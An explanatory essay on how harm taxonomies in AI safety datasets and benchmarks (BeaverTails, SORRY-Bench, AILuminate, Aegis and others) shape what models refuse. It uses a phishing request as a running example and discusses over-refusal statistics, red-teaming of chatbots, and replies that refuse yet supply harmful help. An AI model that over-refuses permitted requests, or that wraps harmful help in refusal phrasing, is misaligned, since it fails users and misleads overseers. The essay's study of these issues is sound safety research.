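# How harm taxonomies in safety datasets shape what aligned models refuse

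## What is a harm taxonomy, and where does it enter a model's training?

A harm taxonomy is a list of kinds of harm, called harm categories, with a definition of each. Examples of categories are fraud, self-harm and hate speech. People use these taxonomies to label data or to state a policy. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use them when they teach a model which requests to answer and which to decline. A refusal is a response in which the model declines all or part of a request.

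Taxonomies range from a handful of entries to hundreds. *Opir* (2026), a project on safety classifiers, uses three levels, with 16 broad categories, 126 narrower ones and 854 labels at the bottom. *PsychoSafe* (2026), which merged the categories of 16 public test collections, notes that such collections also vary substantially in how they define and sort harm.

A harm category can have an influence at five points: the developer's policy, the collection of prompts, the annotation form, the training signal, and the test set. Its influence varies a good deal among them, and following a single request through all five helps show the differences.

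### One request, three headings

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to write a phishing email that seems to come from a company's IT department and asks staff to confirm their passwords. A taxonomy could correctly file this request under fraud, because the sender deceives people for gain, under privacy violations, because passwords are private information, or under computer intrusion, because phishing is a common first step in breaking into a system. *STRIKE* (2026), a taxonomy of cybercrime, lists credential theft, unauthorised access, identity fraud and privacy breaches among the effects of phishing.

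Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, has classified the parts of this request in at least three ways. One archived version of its policy put phishing, unauthorised access and privacy violations under a single heading for abusive or fraudulent content. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024) puts phishing under fraud, but unauthorised access by social engineering (tricking people to get into a system) under privacy and identity. A new section on attacks against computers and networks took effect in September 2025, which Anthropic (2025) said it added because models were becoming more able to act as agents. The current *Usage Policy* puts unauthorised access by social engineering in that section, keeps phishing under fraud, and puts access to private data without permission under privacy. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) also has separate headings for fraud, malicious cyber activity and privacy.

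All of these documents rule the request out, but the heading it falls under still matters, partly because exceptions attach to headings. Companies routinely send their own staff fake phishing emails to test security. The computer systems section of Anthropic's policy exempts security testing that the system's owner has authorised, but the fraud section, which names phishing and social engineering, has no such exemption. Under a literal reading, the same email is acceptable as a security test and forbidden as phishing. A sensible reviewer would probably allow the exercise under either heading, since nobody is being defrauded, but this requires the reviewer's own judgement, and someone who turns the policy into thousands of training examples has to make such judgements thousands of times.

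### The policy and the prompts

A content policy is a developer's written statement of what people may use its model for, or what the model may produce. Its categories can separate what is allowed from what is forbidden, and can include exceptions, but they don't affect the model's behaviour until someone turns them into training examples, instructions or tests. Some developers link their policies closely to their models' behaviour. For example, OpenAI writes in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for one of its current models, that reasoning lets its models follow specific guidelines and policies the company has set.

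The policy also determines what counts as over-refusal, which is refusing a request that the policy allows. Declining to write the email for the staff exercise is over-refusal if the policy allows the exercise, but correct if the policy forbids it. Measuring over-refusal therefore requires choosing a policy first.

Next, dataset builders collect prompts, often using the categories as quotas. For example, *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how models word their refusals, used the 14 categories of Llama Guard 3, a guard model from Meta. (A guard model is a separate classifier that labels prompts or responses as safe or unsafe, often with a harm category.) The study took ten prompts from each category, 140 in all, mostly from an existing benchmark. It drew another 60 from a large pool of real chatbot conversations, with a cap on each category.

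Llama Guard 3 has no fraud category, so the phishing email would presumably go under Non-Violent Crimes or Privacy. The quota guarantees ten prompts for each of those. The 60 prompts from real conversations include none from either category, so a set collected only that way would have missed both. Hate, sexual content and child sexual exploitation account for 44 of the 60, even with the caps. This was a test set, but anyone who assembles harmful prompts for training also has to choose between filling category quotas and sampling real conversations.

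A quota guarantees only the number of prompts in a category, so ten prompts under Non-Violent Crimes could all be about shoplifting. A category without a quota may stay nearly empty. Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) acknowledged that child abuse and animal abuse were underrepresented in *BeaverTails*, an early public dataset of questions and answers, though both were among its 14 harm categories.

### The form, and what exactly it labels

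Annotators read each item and record a judgement, though a language model now often does this instead. The most important judgement for training is the safety label, which marks the item as safe or unsafe overall. This label can depend on the harm categories. In BeaverTails, the annotator checks each item against 14 categories, and the item is unsafe if the annotator finds a risk under any one of them.

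Under that rule, moving phishing from one category to another doesn't change the safety label. Two annotators can disagree about whether the email is fraud or a privacy violation and still agree that it is unsafe. But if a category is deleted and no remaining one plausibly covers the harm, an annotator who follows the form ticks nothing, and the item is labelled safe. In practice, annotators may stretch a neighbouring category to fit, which reduces this effect but doesn't remove it.

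The form also has to specify whether the annotator is judging the prompt, the response, or the two as a pair. Suppose the model declines the phishing request and suggests that the company's security team run an authorised exercise instead. The prompt is unsafe, but the response is safe, and so is the pair under the BeaverTails instructions, because Ji and colleagues told annotators that a good answer can remove the risk of a bad question. Two teams using the same taxonomy could therefore label this conversation differently if one judged the prompt and the other judged the response or the pair.

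A response can also be harmless on its own but unsafe when paired with the request. If the model writes the email well, the text will look like an ordinary notice from an IT department, and an annotator who sees only the response has little reason to object to it. The harm is plain once the annotator sees the request too. The BeaverTails instructions contain a starker example of an unsafe pair, in which a question makes an antisemitic claim and the answer is "I agree!"

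Some replies combine a refusal with harmful help. For example, the model apologises, declines to help with phishing, and then supplies a "sample for educational purposes" that anyone could send. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) explicitly counts such replies as harmful compliance, because usable help towards the harmful goal outranks any warning or refusal phrase. It labels an answer a refusal only if the answer withholds that help, either by refusing explicitly or by effectively redirecting the user to something safe. Answers that collapse into repetition or that the judge cannot classify count as neither, so the shares of refusals and harmful answers need not add up to 100%.

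The gap between prompt labels and the other two is large in practice. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) examined 41,944 prompt-response pairs from seven models and found that at least 93% of the responses to prompts labelled malicious were safe. Only 8.5% of the prompts drew a harmful response from any of the models, and just 3.5% of that small group drew one from all seven. Guard models trained on these pairs scored up to 0.885 when they could read the response, and between 0.05 and 0.51 when they saw the prompt alone. (The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which rewards a classifier for finding the harmful cases without raising false alarms; 1 is perfect.)

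These figures are limited because a single language model produced all the labels and the seven models were fairly small open ones, with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Still, they show that labeling a prompt is a poor substitute for judging the conversation. Blocking malicious prompts isn't necessarily wasteful, though, since many of the safe responses were presumably refusals, and a user who would have been refused anyway loses little when a filter blocks the prompt first.

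### The training signal

The category names often don't appear in the data that reach the model. *Characterizing Model-Native Skills* (2026) describes a typical set of demonstrations, which are prompts paired with the responses the model should learn to give. Each harmful query is paired with one of 20 stock refusals of the "I can't assist with that" type, and there are two harmless queries for every harmful one. The sample refusals do not mention fraud, privacy or any other category.

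Much the same happens with a preference dataset, which records which of two responses annotators judged better or safer. Training then makes responses like the preferred ones more likely. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 lists preference selection among the tasks of the company's crowd workers. In BeaverTails, Ji and colleagues say, the 14 harm categories guide annotators in labeling answers safe or unsafe. The harmlessness ranking always places safe answers above unsafe ones, so the categories influence the rankings used in training.

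A taxonomy can affect refusals even if the model never sees the category names, because it determines which examples are in the training data and which are labeled unsafe. For example, a developer whose taxonomy includes cybercrime might collect a few hundred phishing requests and pair each with a refusal, while a developer without that category collects none. Only the first developer's model is then trained on phishing refusals, though neither model sees "cybercrime" as a label. Experiments would be needed to tell whether the second model would refuse phishing requests anyway, because of what it learned about other kinds of deceit.

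A new category name matters only if it leads someone to collect, judge or weigh examples differently. If a developer files phishing under cybercrime instead of fraud but keeps the same prompts, target responses and verdicts, the training data are identical, and a model trained only on those data will come out the same.

A taxonomy that lists only harms has no category for a question about how to recognise a phishing email, and a model that is trained on phishing only alongside refusals might learn to refuse the topic altogether. *Opir* includes benign categories in its taxonomy, such as defensive cybersecurity and general medical information, so that an example can involve a sensitive subject without being labelled unsafe. Opir is a classifier, not a chatbot, but training data for either can have the same gap in coverage.

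What a model refuses also depends on how its developer trains it to handle unsafe requests. With GPT-5, OpenAI moved away from training on refusals towards what it calls safe completions, which means training the model to give answers whose content is safe. It reported that GPT-5 was safer and substantially more helpful than o3, an earlier model trained to refuse, and that the safety gain was clearest on requests with both harmful and legitimate uses, such as help with a security team's phishing exercise. Under this approach, a harm category can limit what goes into an answer without requiring the model to decline the whole request.

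Guard models, by contrast, often learn category names. *GLiGuard* (2026) used another language model to add harm categories to the unsafe examples in its training data, and tested the guard separately on prompts and responses. A guard can stop an exchange that the chatbot would have completed. Anthropic warns users that its real-time safeguards may block an output, and that a block does not by itself mean they have broken its policy. To the user, a block can look just like a refusal by the model, although a separate classifier, possibly trained on a different taxonomy, made the decision.

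### The test set

Most public safety datasets exist for testing. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues) reviewed 144 open datasets released up to December 2024 and found that 112 were for evaluation only. Of the 59 from 2024, 34 took some or all of their content from older datasets, so one team's choices about what to collect can carry over into another team's test.

HarmBench, a public test set of about 400 harmful requests, has seven content categories. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), an audit of safety benchmarks, counts 100 items on copyright, 67 on cybercrime, 63 on illegal activities and 25 on harassment, with the rest spread over misinformation, chemical or biological harm and a general category. Fraud and privacy have no category of their own. The phishing email would have to go under cybercrime or illegal activities, and no category score would show that a model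 was unusually careless with personal data.

When a results table does have rows for the relevant categories, a test prompt's category determines which row records a failure. OpenAI gives separate scores for illicit behaviour and personal data in a table of spoken tests for its voice model GPT-Live-1. The new model scored 0.97 on both, while a comparison system, AVM, scored 0.63 on illicit behaviour and 0.90 on personal data. If a model wrote our phishing email during such a test, the failure would lower one score or the other, depending on which category someone had assigned the prompt to beforehand.

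Over-refusal has to be measured separately, with harmless prompts and its own score. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI measures whether responses to difficult requests comply with its safety policies, and separately whether the model refuses legitimate requests. A model can do well on one measure and less well on the other. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1, which shares its weights with Fable 5.1, rarely over-refused harmless requests on sensitive topics but gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models had.

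Because a model is tested after its training is over, the categories in a test set can only affect what the developer does next. OpenAI built its current tests around cases where its existing models were not yet giving ideal responses, and says it continues to monitor the same categories after launch and adjusts its safeguards. A low score in one category gives the developer a reason to collect more prompts of that kind, while a harm with no category has to be noticed some other way.

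## How are the category lists drawn up?

The people who build safety datasets have made their category lists by working categories out with annotators, copying company policies, merging earlier lists, or having a committee decide. The method visibly affects which categories end up on the list. Anthropic collected safety data without any list in 2022, and some later lists grew out of that data.

### Starting without a list

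Anthropic hired crowdworkers to red-team its models, that is, to try to get harmful output from them. At each turn of a conversation, the worker picked the more harmful of two possible replies, and these choices became a preference dataset. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) explains that the workers largely used their own intuitions about what was harmful. Anthropic hoped that variety and the "wisdom of the crowd" would make the data as valuable as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues collected 38,961 attacks in the same way and deliberately left "harmful" undefined because they considered the concept complex and subjective.

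Harms can be missed even without a list, because the workers choose what to try. About 50 of the roughly 300 workers produced some 80% of the attacks, and the instructions encouraged workers to stay within topics they could tolerate. Most earned a fixed sum per set of five conversations, and some saved time with templates, such as asking for an insulting word for one group after another. Ganguli and colleagues saw no attacks involving the models' ability to write code, although the models had learned some Python. They thought experts might have tried such attacks if invited.

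Ganguli and colleagues wrote 20 topic tags after collecting the conversations. They drew on earlier taxonomies of language-model harms, the technology industry's content moderation guidelines and their own reading of the 100 most harmful conversations. Reviewers then put up to two tags on each of 1,000 conversations. Discrimination, hate speech and violence were among the most common tags, while child abuse, self-harm and animal abuse were among the rarer ones. Reviewers also often chose "Other", which Ganguli and colleagues took as a sign that no fixed set of tags was likely to be comprehensive.

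This order of work is unusual. *The Responsible Foundation Model Development Cheatsheet* (2024), a review of tools for model developers, describes almost all the taxonomies it covers as top-down, meaning that someone defines the categories and then finds or writes prompts to match. In the bottom-up alternative it describes, red-teamers invent their own categories, which are standardised later. Anthropic's method was about halfway between the two, since the conversations came first but the researchers wrote the tags.

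### Lists made for annotators

BeaverTails, the dataset with 14 harm categories, began with many of the same conversations. Ji and colleagues took opening questions from Anthropic's red-team data and from a Chinese safety test. They had Alpaca-7B, a small open model, answer the questions, and had more than 70 annotators judge the results.

For the first two weeks, the annotators worked in one pass, deciding whether a question and answer were safe overall and then ranking the competing answers. Annotators and researchers disagreed about how much a factual error should count against an answer's harmlessness, and about how a model should handle subjects like gun control or the legalisation of marijuana. A large part of the ranking data became unusable.

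Ji and colleagues concluded that their criteria had been too simple. They replaced the single overall judgement with 14 narrower ones, one per category, and moved the ranking to a second stage, where annotators compared answers already labelled for safety. Agreement in their quality checks rose by about 15%. They made both changes at once, so it isn't clear how much each contributed to the gain.

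The 14 categories therefore served largely to help annotators reach the same verdict. Overlap between categories matters little for that purpose, since ticking any one of them settles the verdict. As a classification of harm, though, the list is rather odd. The notes for annotators put hacking under financial crime, next to stealing a neighbour's dog. They class strong opinions about eating dog meat as unsafe, under controversial topics. A model must refuse to give out a relative's private details, because it cannot verify who the user's relatives are. Plagiarised essays, pranks and nuisance calls count as "non-violent unethical behavior", so the list reaches well beyond crime.

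The full dataset has 99,734 different question-answer pairs from 16,851 prompts. Each pair has 3.34 annotations on average, for a total of 333,963.

A year later, an overlapping team (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) redrew the list for *PKU-SafeRLHF*, settling on 19 categories after several rounds of discussion with their annotators about existing datasets and research. The new list adds headings for cybercrime, copyright, human trafficking and environmental damage, but drops the BeaverTails headings for self-harm, child abuse, terrorism and misinformation. Suicide appears as a possible result of psychological harm, and the sexual exploitation of children appears as an example of severe harm under sexual content. The annotators could still mark such material as unsafe, but a count by category would no longer show how much there was.

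Two of the new headings are national security and public order. The first covers subverting the government and "splitting the country", and examples of the second include organised, unauthorised, medium-sized protests. Both headings presumably reflect the law and politics of China, where the team works. A team in Europe or the United States probably wouldn't list an unauthorised protest as a harm in its own right.

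PKU-SafeRLHF also grades severity, with levels inspired partly by film and video game ratings, by the US emergency agency FEMA and by Anthropic's policy on dangerous capabilities. The grade depends on how far the harm spreads and who would have to deal with it:

- Minor harm is something a person can handle without outside help.
- Moderate harm calls for the government or professionals to step in.
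- Severe harm hits groups of people and takes national or international resources to repair.

The severity grades measure scale more than how wrong an act is. Leaking a friend's phone number is minor, leaking millions of health records is severe, and violence that kills one person is moderate. A model that refused only "severe" requests would therefore not refuse a request for help with violence that would kill one person.

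The more important change was the source of the prompts. For BeaverTails, the researchers applied categories to questions that red-teamers had already asked. For PKU-SafeRLHF, Ji and colleagues selected 30 example prompts per category and wrote safety guidelines for each. They then had language models write new prompts that broke one of the guidelines, in sets of three from minor to severe. Models wrote 77.6% of the 44,600 prompts this way, and a harm outside the 19 categories could get into that part of the data only by accident.

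### Company policy as a template

A quicker way to draw up a list is to copy a developer's policy. *Language Models are Homer Simpson!* (Bhardwaj, Do and Poria, 2024) introduced CatQA to test whether a model had lost its safety training after further training on something else, such as mathematics or Hindi. CatQA's 11 categories come from a list of prohibited uses that Qi and colleagues compiled in 2023 from the policies of OpenAI and Meta. Bhardwaj and colleagues split each category into five subcategories and wrote ten questions for each subcategory, 550 in all, with help from a capable language model without safety training. They do not name the model for fear of misuse.

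A company's policy covers whatever the company doesn't want its product used for, and much of that is legal. So CatQA lists political campaigning, adult content and tailored financial advice alongside child abuse and malware. Its subcategories of harm include lobbying and retirement planning, but not cruelty to animals or damage to the environment. The phishing email from the earlier example has its own subcategory under fraud.

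The move from policy to test also changed what some headings meant. A rule against tailored financial advice presumably exists because a chatbot may give bad advice to someone who relies on it. Such a rule would cover an ordinary question about how to invest a pension. But the sample question for retirement planning is about exploiting tax loopholes, and the one for personal investment advice is about using weak regulation to do naked short selling. The sample for "adult-themed humor" is about drugging someone to assault them.

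Bhardwaj and colleagues kept the companies' headings and filled them with questions from people who mean harm. This was reasonable, since they wanted questions that a safe model should not answer. But a model could refuse every such question and still give users pension plans, so a good score under the financial heading is weak evidence that the model follows the policy the heading came from.

### Merging ten benchmarks

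Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) built the category list for *SORRY-Bench* from ten earlier safety benchmarks, including HarmBench. They pooled the categories and split up the vague ones, replacing "illegal activities", for example, with narrower entries such as fraud and animal-related crimes.

They then checked the draft against the old benchmarks' prompts. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, assigned each prompt to a category or to "Others". Four of the researchers read every prompt in "Others" and decided whether to add a category or split an existing one. They repeated the process until all four agreed that no more changes were needed. The final list has 44 categories in four broad domains.

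Sorting the old prompts into one scheme also showed that the earlier collections were unbalanced. Together they had about three times as many prompts on fraud as on self-harm. SORRY-Bench has ten requests per category, 440 in all, and Xie and colleagues had to write many of them because the older sets had too few. Only 26 of the 440 are identical to an earlier prompt.

Merging tends to produce a long list, since a harm makes the list if even one earlier team included it. Xie and colleagues wanted a long list, and they expect users to pick the categories that matter to them and ignore the rest. They mention legal advice as something that one developer might allow and another forbid. The check for gaps is the weak point. Reading the prompts left in "Others" is a good way to find harms that the draft missed, but it can't reveal a harm that is absent from all ten benchmarks.

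### A committee's list

MLCommons, a nonprofit consortium that runs benchmarks for the AI industry, wanted a list that companies, researchers and governments would all accept. Its first attempt took ten weeks. According to *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024), a small group of authors did most of the drafting, with comments from a larger working group at weekly meetings. They interviewed 12 experts from civil society and reviewed more than 25 existing taxonomies and more than 50 safety datasets. They gave priority to harms that met at least one of three conditions:

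- Countries widely recognise the activity as illegal.
- It poses a heightened risk to society, as with help in making weapons of mass destruction.
- It poses a heightened risk to individuals, as with the release of private information.

This produced 13 categories, and the first version of the benchmark tested seven of them. The finished benchmark, AILuminate, has 12 because election advice no longer has its own category. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) calls the categories hazards, meaning possible sources of harm, and sorts them into three groups. The physical hazards are violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons. The nonphysical hazards are nonviolent crimes, hate, privacy, defamation and intellectual property. The contextual hazards are sexual content and specialised advice (financial, medical, legal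 and electoral). Contextual hazards can be harmless in one product and unacceptable in another, so a company that uses the benchmark may leave them out.

When many parties must agree on a list of harms, it tends to shrink to the ones they all object to. AILuminate has no equivalent of the BeaverTails categories for controversial topics or unethical but legal behaviour, and no general category for misinformation. The first version also excluded offences that normally bring only a municipal fine, such as littering. Ghosh and colleagues describe the physical and nonphysical hazards as a minimum and expect some companies to be stricter.

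Some of the categories are also very broad. The nonviolent crimes category includes fraud, hacking, theft, arson, drug dealing, labour trafficking and the illegal manufacture of guns, so our phishing email would fall in the same category as vandalism.

The AILuminate definitions are more precise than most about what a model may say. For most of the crime categories, a response may describe the crime but not "enable, encourage, or endorse" it. For specialised advice, a response passes if it includes a suitable disclaimer, and annotators are told not to check whether the advice is right. CatQA and AILuminate both list financial advice, but CatQA tests whether a model helps with shady finance, while AILuminate tests whether it adds a disclaimer.

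The 12 categories have not changed since. Version 1.1 added French in February 2025, as insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities* (2025) reported. MLCommons still lists 12 on its current page, and its draft benchmark for jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safeguards) uses the same taxonomy. According to the page, MLCommons excludes harms that take a longer context or repeated interactions to show up, such as bias, because each test consists of a single prompt and a single response.

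### Unclear and unlisted cases

With any list, some items eventually turn up that fit no category or that nobody can confidently call unsafe. The Aegis datasets, which the chip company NVIDIA built to train guard models, have a separate label for each case.

The first *AEGIS* (2024) started from the categories shared by OpenAI's Moderation API, Google's Perspective API and Meta's Llama Guard. This made it easier to compare results with those tools. *AEGIS* then separated some categories that Llama Guard had combined, such as hate and violence, because customers might want to treat them differently. It also took profanity and threats from Perspective.

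*AEGIS2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) added the first MLCommons benchmark to these sources and ended up with 12 core categories and nine finer ones. The finer categories mostly cover harms that the core ones leave out, whereas the lower level of a taxonomy usually subdivides the upper level. Annotators who found a conversation unsafe but could not place it in a core category chose "Other", then picked from further suggestions or described the harm in free text. The researchers later standardised these answers.

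The nine categories include fraud, malware, copyright, manipulation and political misinformation. Fraud was probably not a core category because moderation tools developed around offensive language, which a convincing phishing email doesn't contain. Ghosh and colleagues note that there are few examples of the nine, so a guard model has less to learn from than it does for the core categories.

Aegis annotators could choose "Needs Caution" for conversations with too little context to judge. Developers, who know what their product is for, can later count these cases as unsafe to train a strict guard model, or as safe to train a lenient one. A guard for a video game, for example, can tolerate more dark humour than one for an office. Ghosh and colleagues counted these cases as safe in all their reported experiments. BeaverTails annotators could record how certain they were, but still had to label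 each pair safe or unsafe.

### How much of the agreement is inherited?

| List | Year | Categories | Main sources | Intended use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's red-team data | 2022 | None during collection; 20 tags added to a sample | Earlier taxonomies, moderation guidelines, the conversations themselves | Training and research |
| BeaverTails | 2023 | 14 | Earlier research, including Anthropic's tags | Training |
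| PKU-SafeRLHF | 2024 | 19, with 3 severity levels | Existing datasets, discussions with annotators | Training |
| CatQA | 2024 | 11, each with 5 subcategories | OpenAI's and Meta's policies | Testing |
| SORRY-Bench | 2024 | 44 in 4 domains | 10 earlier benchmarks | Testing |
| AILuminate 1.0 | 2025 | 12 in 3 groups | Working group, review of 25+ taxonomies | Testing |
| Aegis 2.0 | 2025 | 12 core and 9 finer | Three moderation tools, MLCommons, annotators' notes | Training guard models |

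All six fixed lists cover privacy and some form of hate or discrimination. The teams did not work independently, so this overlap is weaker evidence of agreement than it would be if they had.

The clearest example of lists building on earlier ones starts with Anthropic's tags. Ji and colleagues name the red-teaming paper as one of three main inspirations for the BeaverTails definitions, and several headings are almost identical, including "terrorism and organized crime" and "non-violent unethical behavior". PKU-SafeRLHF is a sibling dataset of BeaverTails. *Safe RLHF-V* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extends this work to images. It draws on text datasets and usage policies for its list of 9 broad and 20 narrower categories, and keeps the three severity levels.

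A second group of category lists derives from company policy. CatQA took its categories from a list that Qi and colleagues compiled from OpenAI's and Meta's policies. SORRY-Bench, which Qi helped to lead, drew on ten benchmarks, including theirs. If CatQA and SORRY-Bench both treat professional advice as a risk, part of the reason may be a single decision by one company's policy team.

The MLCommons list is harder to trace to particular sources, because MLCommons reviewed more than 25 taxonomies while writing it. MLCommons compared its first version with 17 other taxonomies and found similar categories. The similarity is expected after such a wide review, and does little to confirm that the categories are the right ones. It would be more informative if several teams drew up lists without seeing each other's.

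The shared categories can still be reasonable. Hate speech would probably appear on any list, and common categories make results easier to compare. Borrowing matters more for gaps in coverage, because datasets reuse prompts as well as categories. BeaverTails, for example, has few prompts about child abuse and animal abuse, probably because both were rare in Anthropic's attacks. Aegis 2.0 also took some of its prompts from Anthropic's 2022 data, so a guard model trained in 2025 learned partly from what a small group of crowdworkers had thought to ask three years earlier.

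## Where do the lists disagree, and by how much?

Two harm taxonomies can disagree in four ways:

- One list leaves a harm out. OpenAI's usage policy bans real-money gambling, while Anthropic's has no clause on gambling.
- Two lists use one name for different things. Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, reprint several definitions of harassment. OpenAI's Moderation API, a tool that flags harmful text, counts harassing language "towards any target". AEGIS covers content that could torment or single out real individuals. A stream of insults at an invented character is harassment only under OpenAI's wording.
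- Two lists divide the same ground differently. AEGIS has a separate category for controlled substances, while AILuminate files drug crimes under nonviolent crimes, next to arson and fraud.
- Two lists cover the same harm but set the threshold at different points. The Moderation API flags text that gives advice or instructions for an illicit act. Llama Guard 3 also flags text that encourages or endorses one, so a reply that cheers on a shoplifter without explaining anything would break only Llama Guard's rule.

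When two lists differ only in where they file an item, as with the phishing email, its safety label stays the same, but the other three kinds of difference can change the label from safe to unsafe. Studies that count mismatched category labels usually count all four kinds together, which can make two lists seem to disagree more than they do.

### Six definitions of the same three categories

The most direct measurement comes from the same study, by Berlin and Swanda. They work for Cisco AI Defense, which sells moderation systems, and they recommend their own approach. They assembled six definitions each of harassment, hate speech and non-violent crime, three common categories. Four came from the Moderation API, Llama Guard 3, AILuminate and AEGIS. They wrote the other two themselves, one a single paragraph and the other a long specification that runs to more than 300 lines for harassment.

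GPT-5.4 then applied every definition to 392 conversations from HarmBench. Because the same model applied them all, the differences in its labels come mostly from the definitions.

For hate speech, any two sources disagreed on 1 to 8 conversations in the sample, or 3 to 20 per 1,000. For non-violent crime, they disagreed on 82 to 230, or 209 to 587 per 1,000. Disagreement over harassment fell in between and mostly concerned defamation of politicians and abuse framed as roleplay.

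Berlin and Swanda attribute this to how broad each category is. The core idea of hate speech, attacking people for characteristics such as race or religion, fits in a sentence and appears in nearly the same form in all the definitions. Non-violent crime ranges from copyright infringement to drug manufacture to hacking, and a one-paragraph definition can't establish which of these belong.

This explanation is probably right, but HarmBench exaggerates the contrast. It has no hate category, so few of the 392 conversations can show differences between the definitions of hate. It does have about 100 copyright requests. AILuminate and Llama Guard 3, which follows the same taxonomy, put intellectual property in its own category, while Cisco's specification counts piracy as a non-violent crime. Two definitions that differed only on the copyright requests would still differ on about 255 conversations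 per 1,000.

Some of the measured disagreement is therefore likely to be about which category a harm belongs in. A developer who blocks everything on AILuminate's list would refuse a piracy request, and so would one who follows Cisco's specification. Berlin and Swanda compared the definitions one category at a time, so their figures don't measure how often two complete lists disagree about whether a conversation is harmful. That number matters more for refusals, and I expect it to be well below 587.

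HarmBench's labels can't resolve the disagreement because its paper and code give no rules for what belongs in each category. Testing tools such as Promptfoo and Garak include its prompts, so companies that use these tools also adopt its unwritten category boundaries.

### What 300 lines can settle

Berlin and Swanda call each long specification a constitution, but it is a rulebook for labelling one category, not a statement of how a model should behave. Under the harassment constitution, the label applies only when there is a real target, hostile personal intent, and behaviour that is sustained, coordinated or threatening. The document also contains worked examples, a growing list of edge cases, and rulings on neighbouring categories.

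A person decides what the category should mean, for instance by ruling that a flagged message was only professional criticism, and an AI model redrafts the relevant passages. Models from different companies then apply the draft to real conversations. Where their results differ, the draft may be ambiguous, so an AI model proposes an amendment and a person accepts, changes or rejects it.

Berlin and Swanda tested the result on WildChat, a public collection of about a million real ChatGPT conversations. For each category, they sampled 200 conversations that looked harmful and 1,000 that looked harmless, then weighted the results to match ordinary traffic. Six models labelled every conversation twice, once using Cisco's paragraph and once using the specification.

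The specification cut disagreement between models by a factor of up to 57. This headline figure comes from the best single case, in which GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Opus 4.6 went from 22.9 disagreements per 1,000 to 0.4 on whether a user intended harassment. For the same two models, disagreement fell from 7.2 to 2.8 on criminal intent and from 2.9 to 0.6 on hateful intent. The smallest gain was between Gemini 3.1 and Opus on hateful content, where disagreement fell from 2.5 to 1.7, a difference within the margin of error.

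Berlin and Swanda credit the improvement to the specification's explicit exclusions. It includes rules for classifying fiction with no real target, rudeness towards an AI, breaches of civil regulations, and security questions with a legitimate use, all of which the paragraph left unclear.

Agreement shows that a rule is clear, but a clear rule can still cover the wrong cases. A definition that flags almost nothing easily produces agreement, and some of the harassment results rest on as few as 16 positive cases. The first version of the harassment specification missed 65% of the harassment in HarmBench. Of the 26 conversations it missed, 17 contained requests for made-up defamatory claims about named politicians, and that version had excluded political criticism of public figures. Amendments lowered the miss rate to 48%, which is still high.

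Even with the finished documents, the three strongest models had 191 disagreements on WildChat. One user asked about building a botnet (a network of remotely controlled computers) on their own machines "for learning", and wanted it to be as hard to detect as possible. Opus classified this as education, and the other five models classified it as help with crime. The specification accepts a plausible lawful purpose, but a wish to avoid detection suggests an unlawful one. Berlin and Swanda found that many such cases depend on how suspicious a reader is of the user to begin with. They had included an instruction on how cautious to be, but the models interpreted it differently.

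Outsiders can't check the specifications, because Cisco has not released them. Berlin and Swanda say the documents contain detailed descriptions of harmful behaviour that people could misuse.

### Intent and content

The specifications also give each conversation two labels per category, one for intent (someone is trying to cause or obtain harm) and one for content (harmful material appears somewhere in the conversation).

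If a user asks for a phishing email and the model refuses, the conversation has harmful intent but no harmful content. If the model writes the email, the conversation has both. Harmful content can also appear without harmful intent, as when a user innocently asks for a summary of a forum thread in which people are coordinating abuse of a real person.

A single label for the whole exchange, as in BeaverTails, does not show whether the prompt or the response was harmful. A consumer chatbot may need to block only the harmful content, while a company's security team may want a record of every employee who asked for a phishing email, even if the model refused. Labeling prompts and responses separately also removes the false disagreement between a team that judges the prompt and one that judges the response.

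### People and models reading the same rules

Four human annotators also labelled the HarmBench conversations using the full specifications. Berlin and Swanda counted how often three of the annotators were not unanimous about intent, and did the same for three models (GPT-5.4, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1).

| Category | Three people, split verdicts per 1,000 | Three models, split verdicts per 1,000 |
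|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 43.4 | 37.9 |
| Non-violent crime | 301.0 | 84.2 |
| Hate speech | 23.0 | 13.5 |

The models agreed more often in every category, but the gap is large only for non-violent crime. For harassment, the gap is about two conversations out of 392.

Berlin and Swanda then examined the 91 cases in which most of the people disagreed with most of the models. Annotators often chose one category when several applied, so a conversation they thought of as financial harm did not get the non-violent crime label. They also reacted to alarming words without working through the rules, for example by flagging a death threat with no identifiable target.

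Piracy may explain much of the human disagreement about crime. Three of the four annotators did not flag a question about downloading a copyrighted film for free, even though the specification lists piracy, and the study counts 100 similar cases. If the annotator who did flag it was in the trio, those cases could account for most of the trio's 118 split verdicts. In that case, a short briefing on piracy might have prevented much of the disagreement.

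The comparison also favours the models because each one read a single specification and answered for one category, whereas annotators had to consider the whole taxonomy. People who judged one category at a time might have done better. Berlin and Swanda acknowledge that they can't separate the benefit of applying rules consistently from that of having the whole document in view.

Sometimes the specification was at fault. One request was for an article arguing that the death toll of the Armenian Genocide was grossly inflated. Only one annotator flagged it as hate speech, and the specification had no rule on genocide denial.

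### Company policies in 2024

Content policies disagree in similar ways, though researchers have mostly compared what the policies mention, without applying them to conversations. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) covers 16 policies from nine AI developers and eight government policies from the European Union, the United States and China. The researchers read each document line by line, without using language models, and sorted the risks named there into four levels, with 4 categories at the top and 314 at the bottom.

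The total is large partly because of how the researchers counted. They combined each type of privacy violation with each type of sensitive data, which gave 72 categories. They did the same with discriminatory acts and protected characteristics, which gave another 60. These combinations make up 42% of the list.

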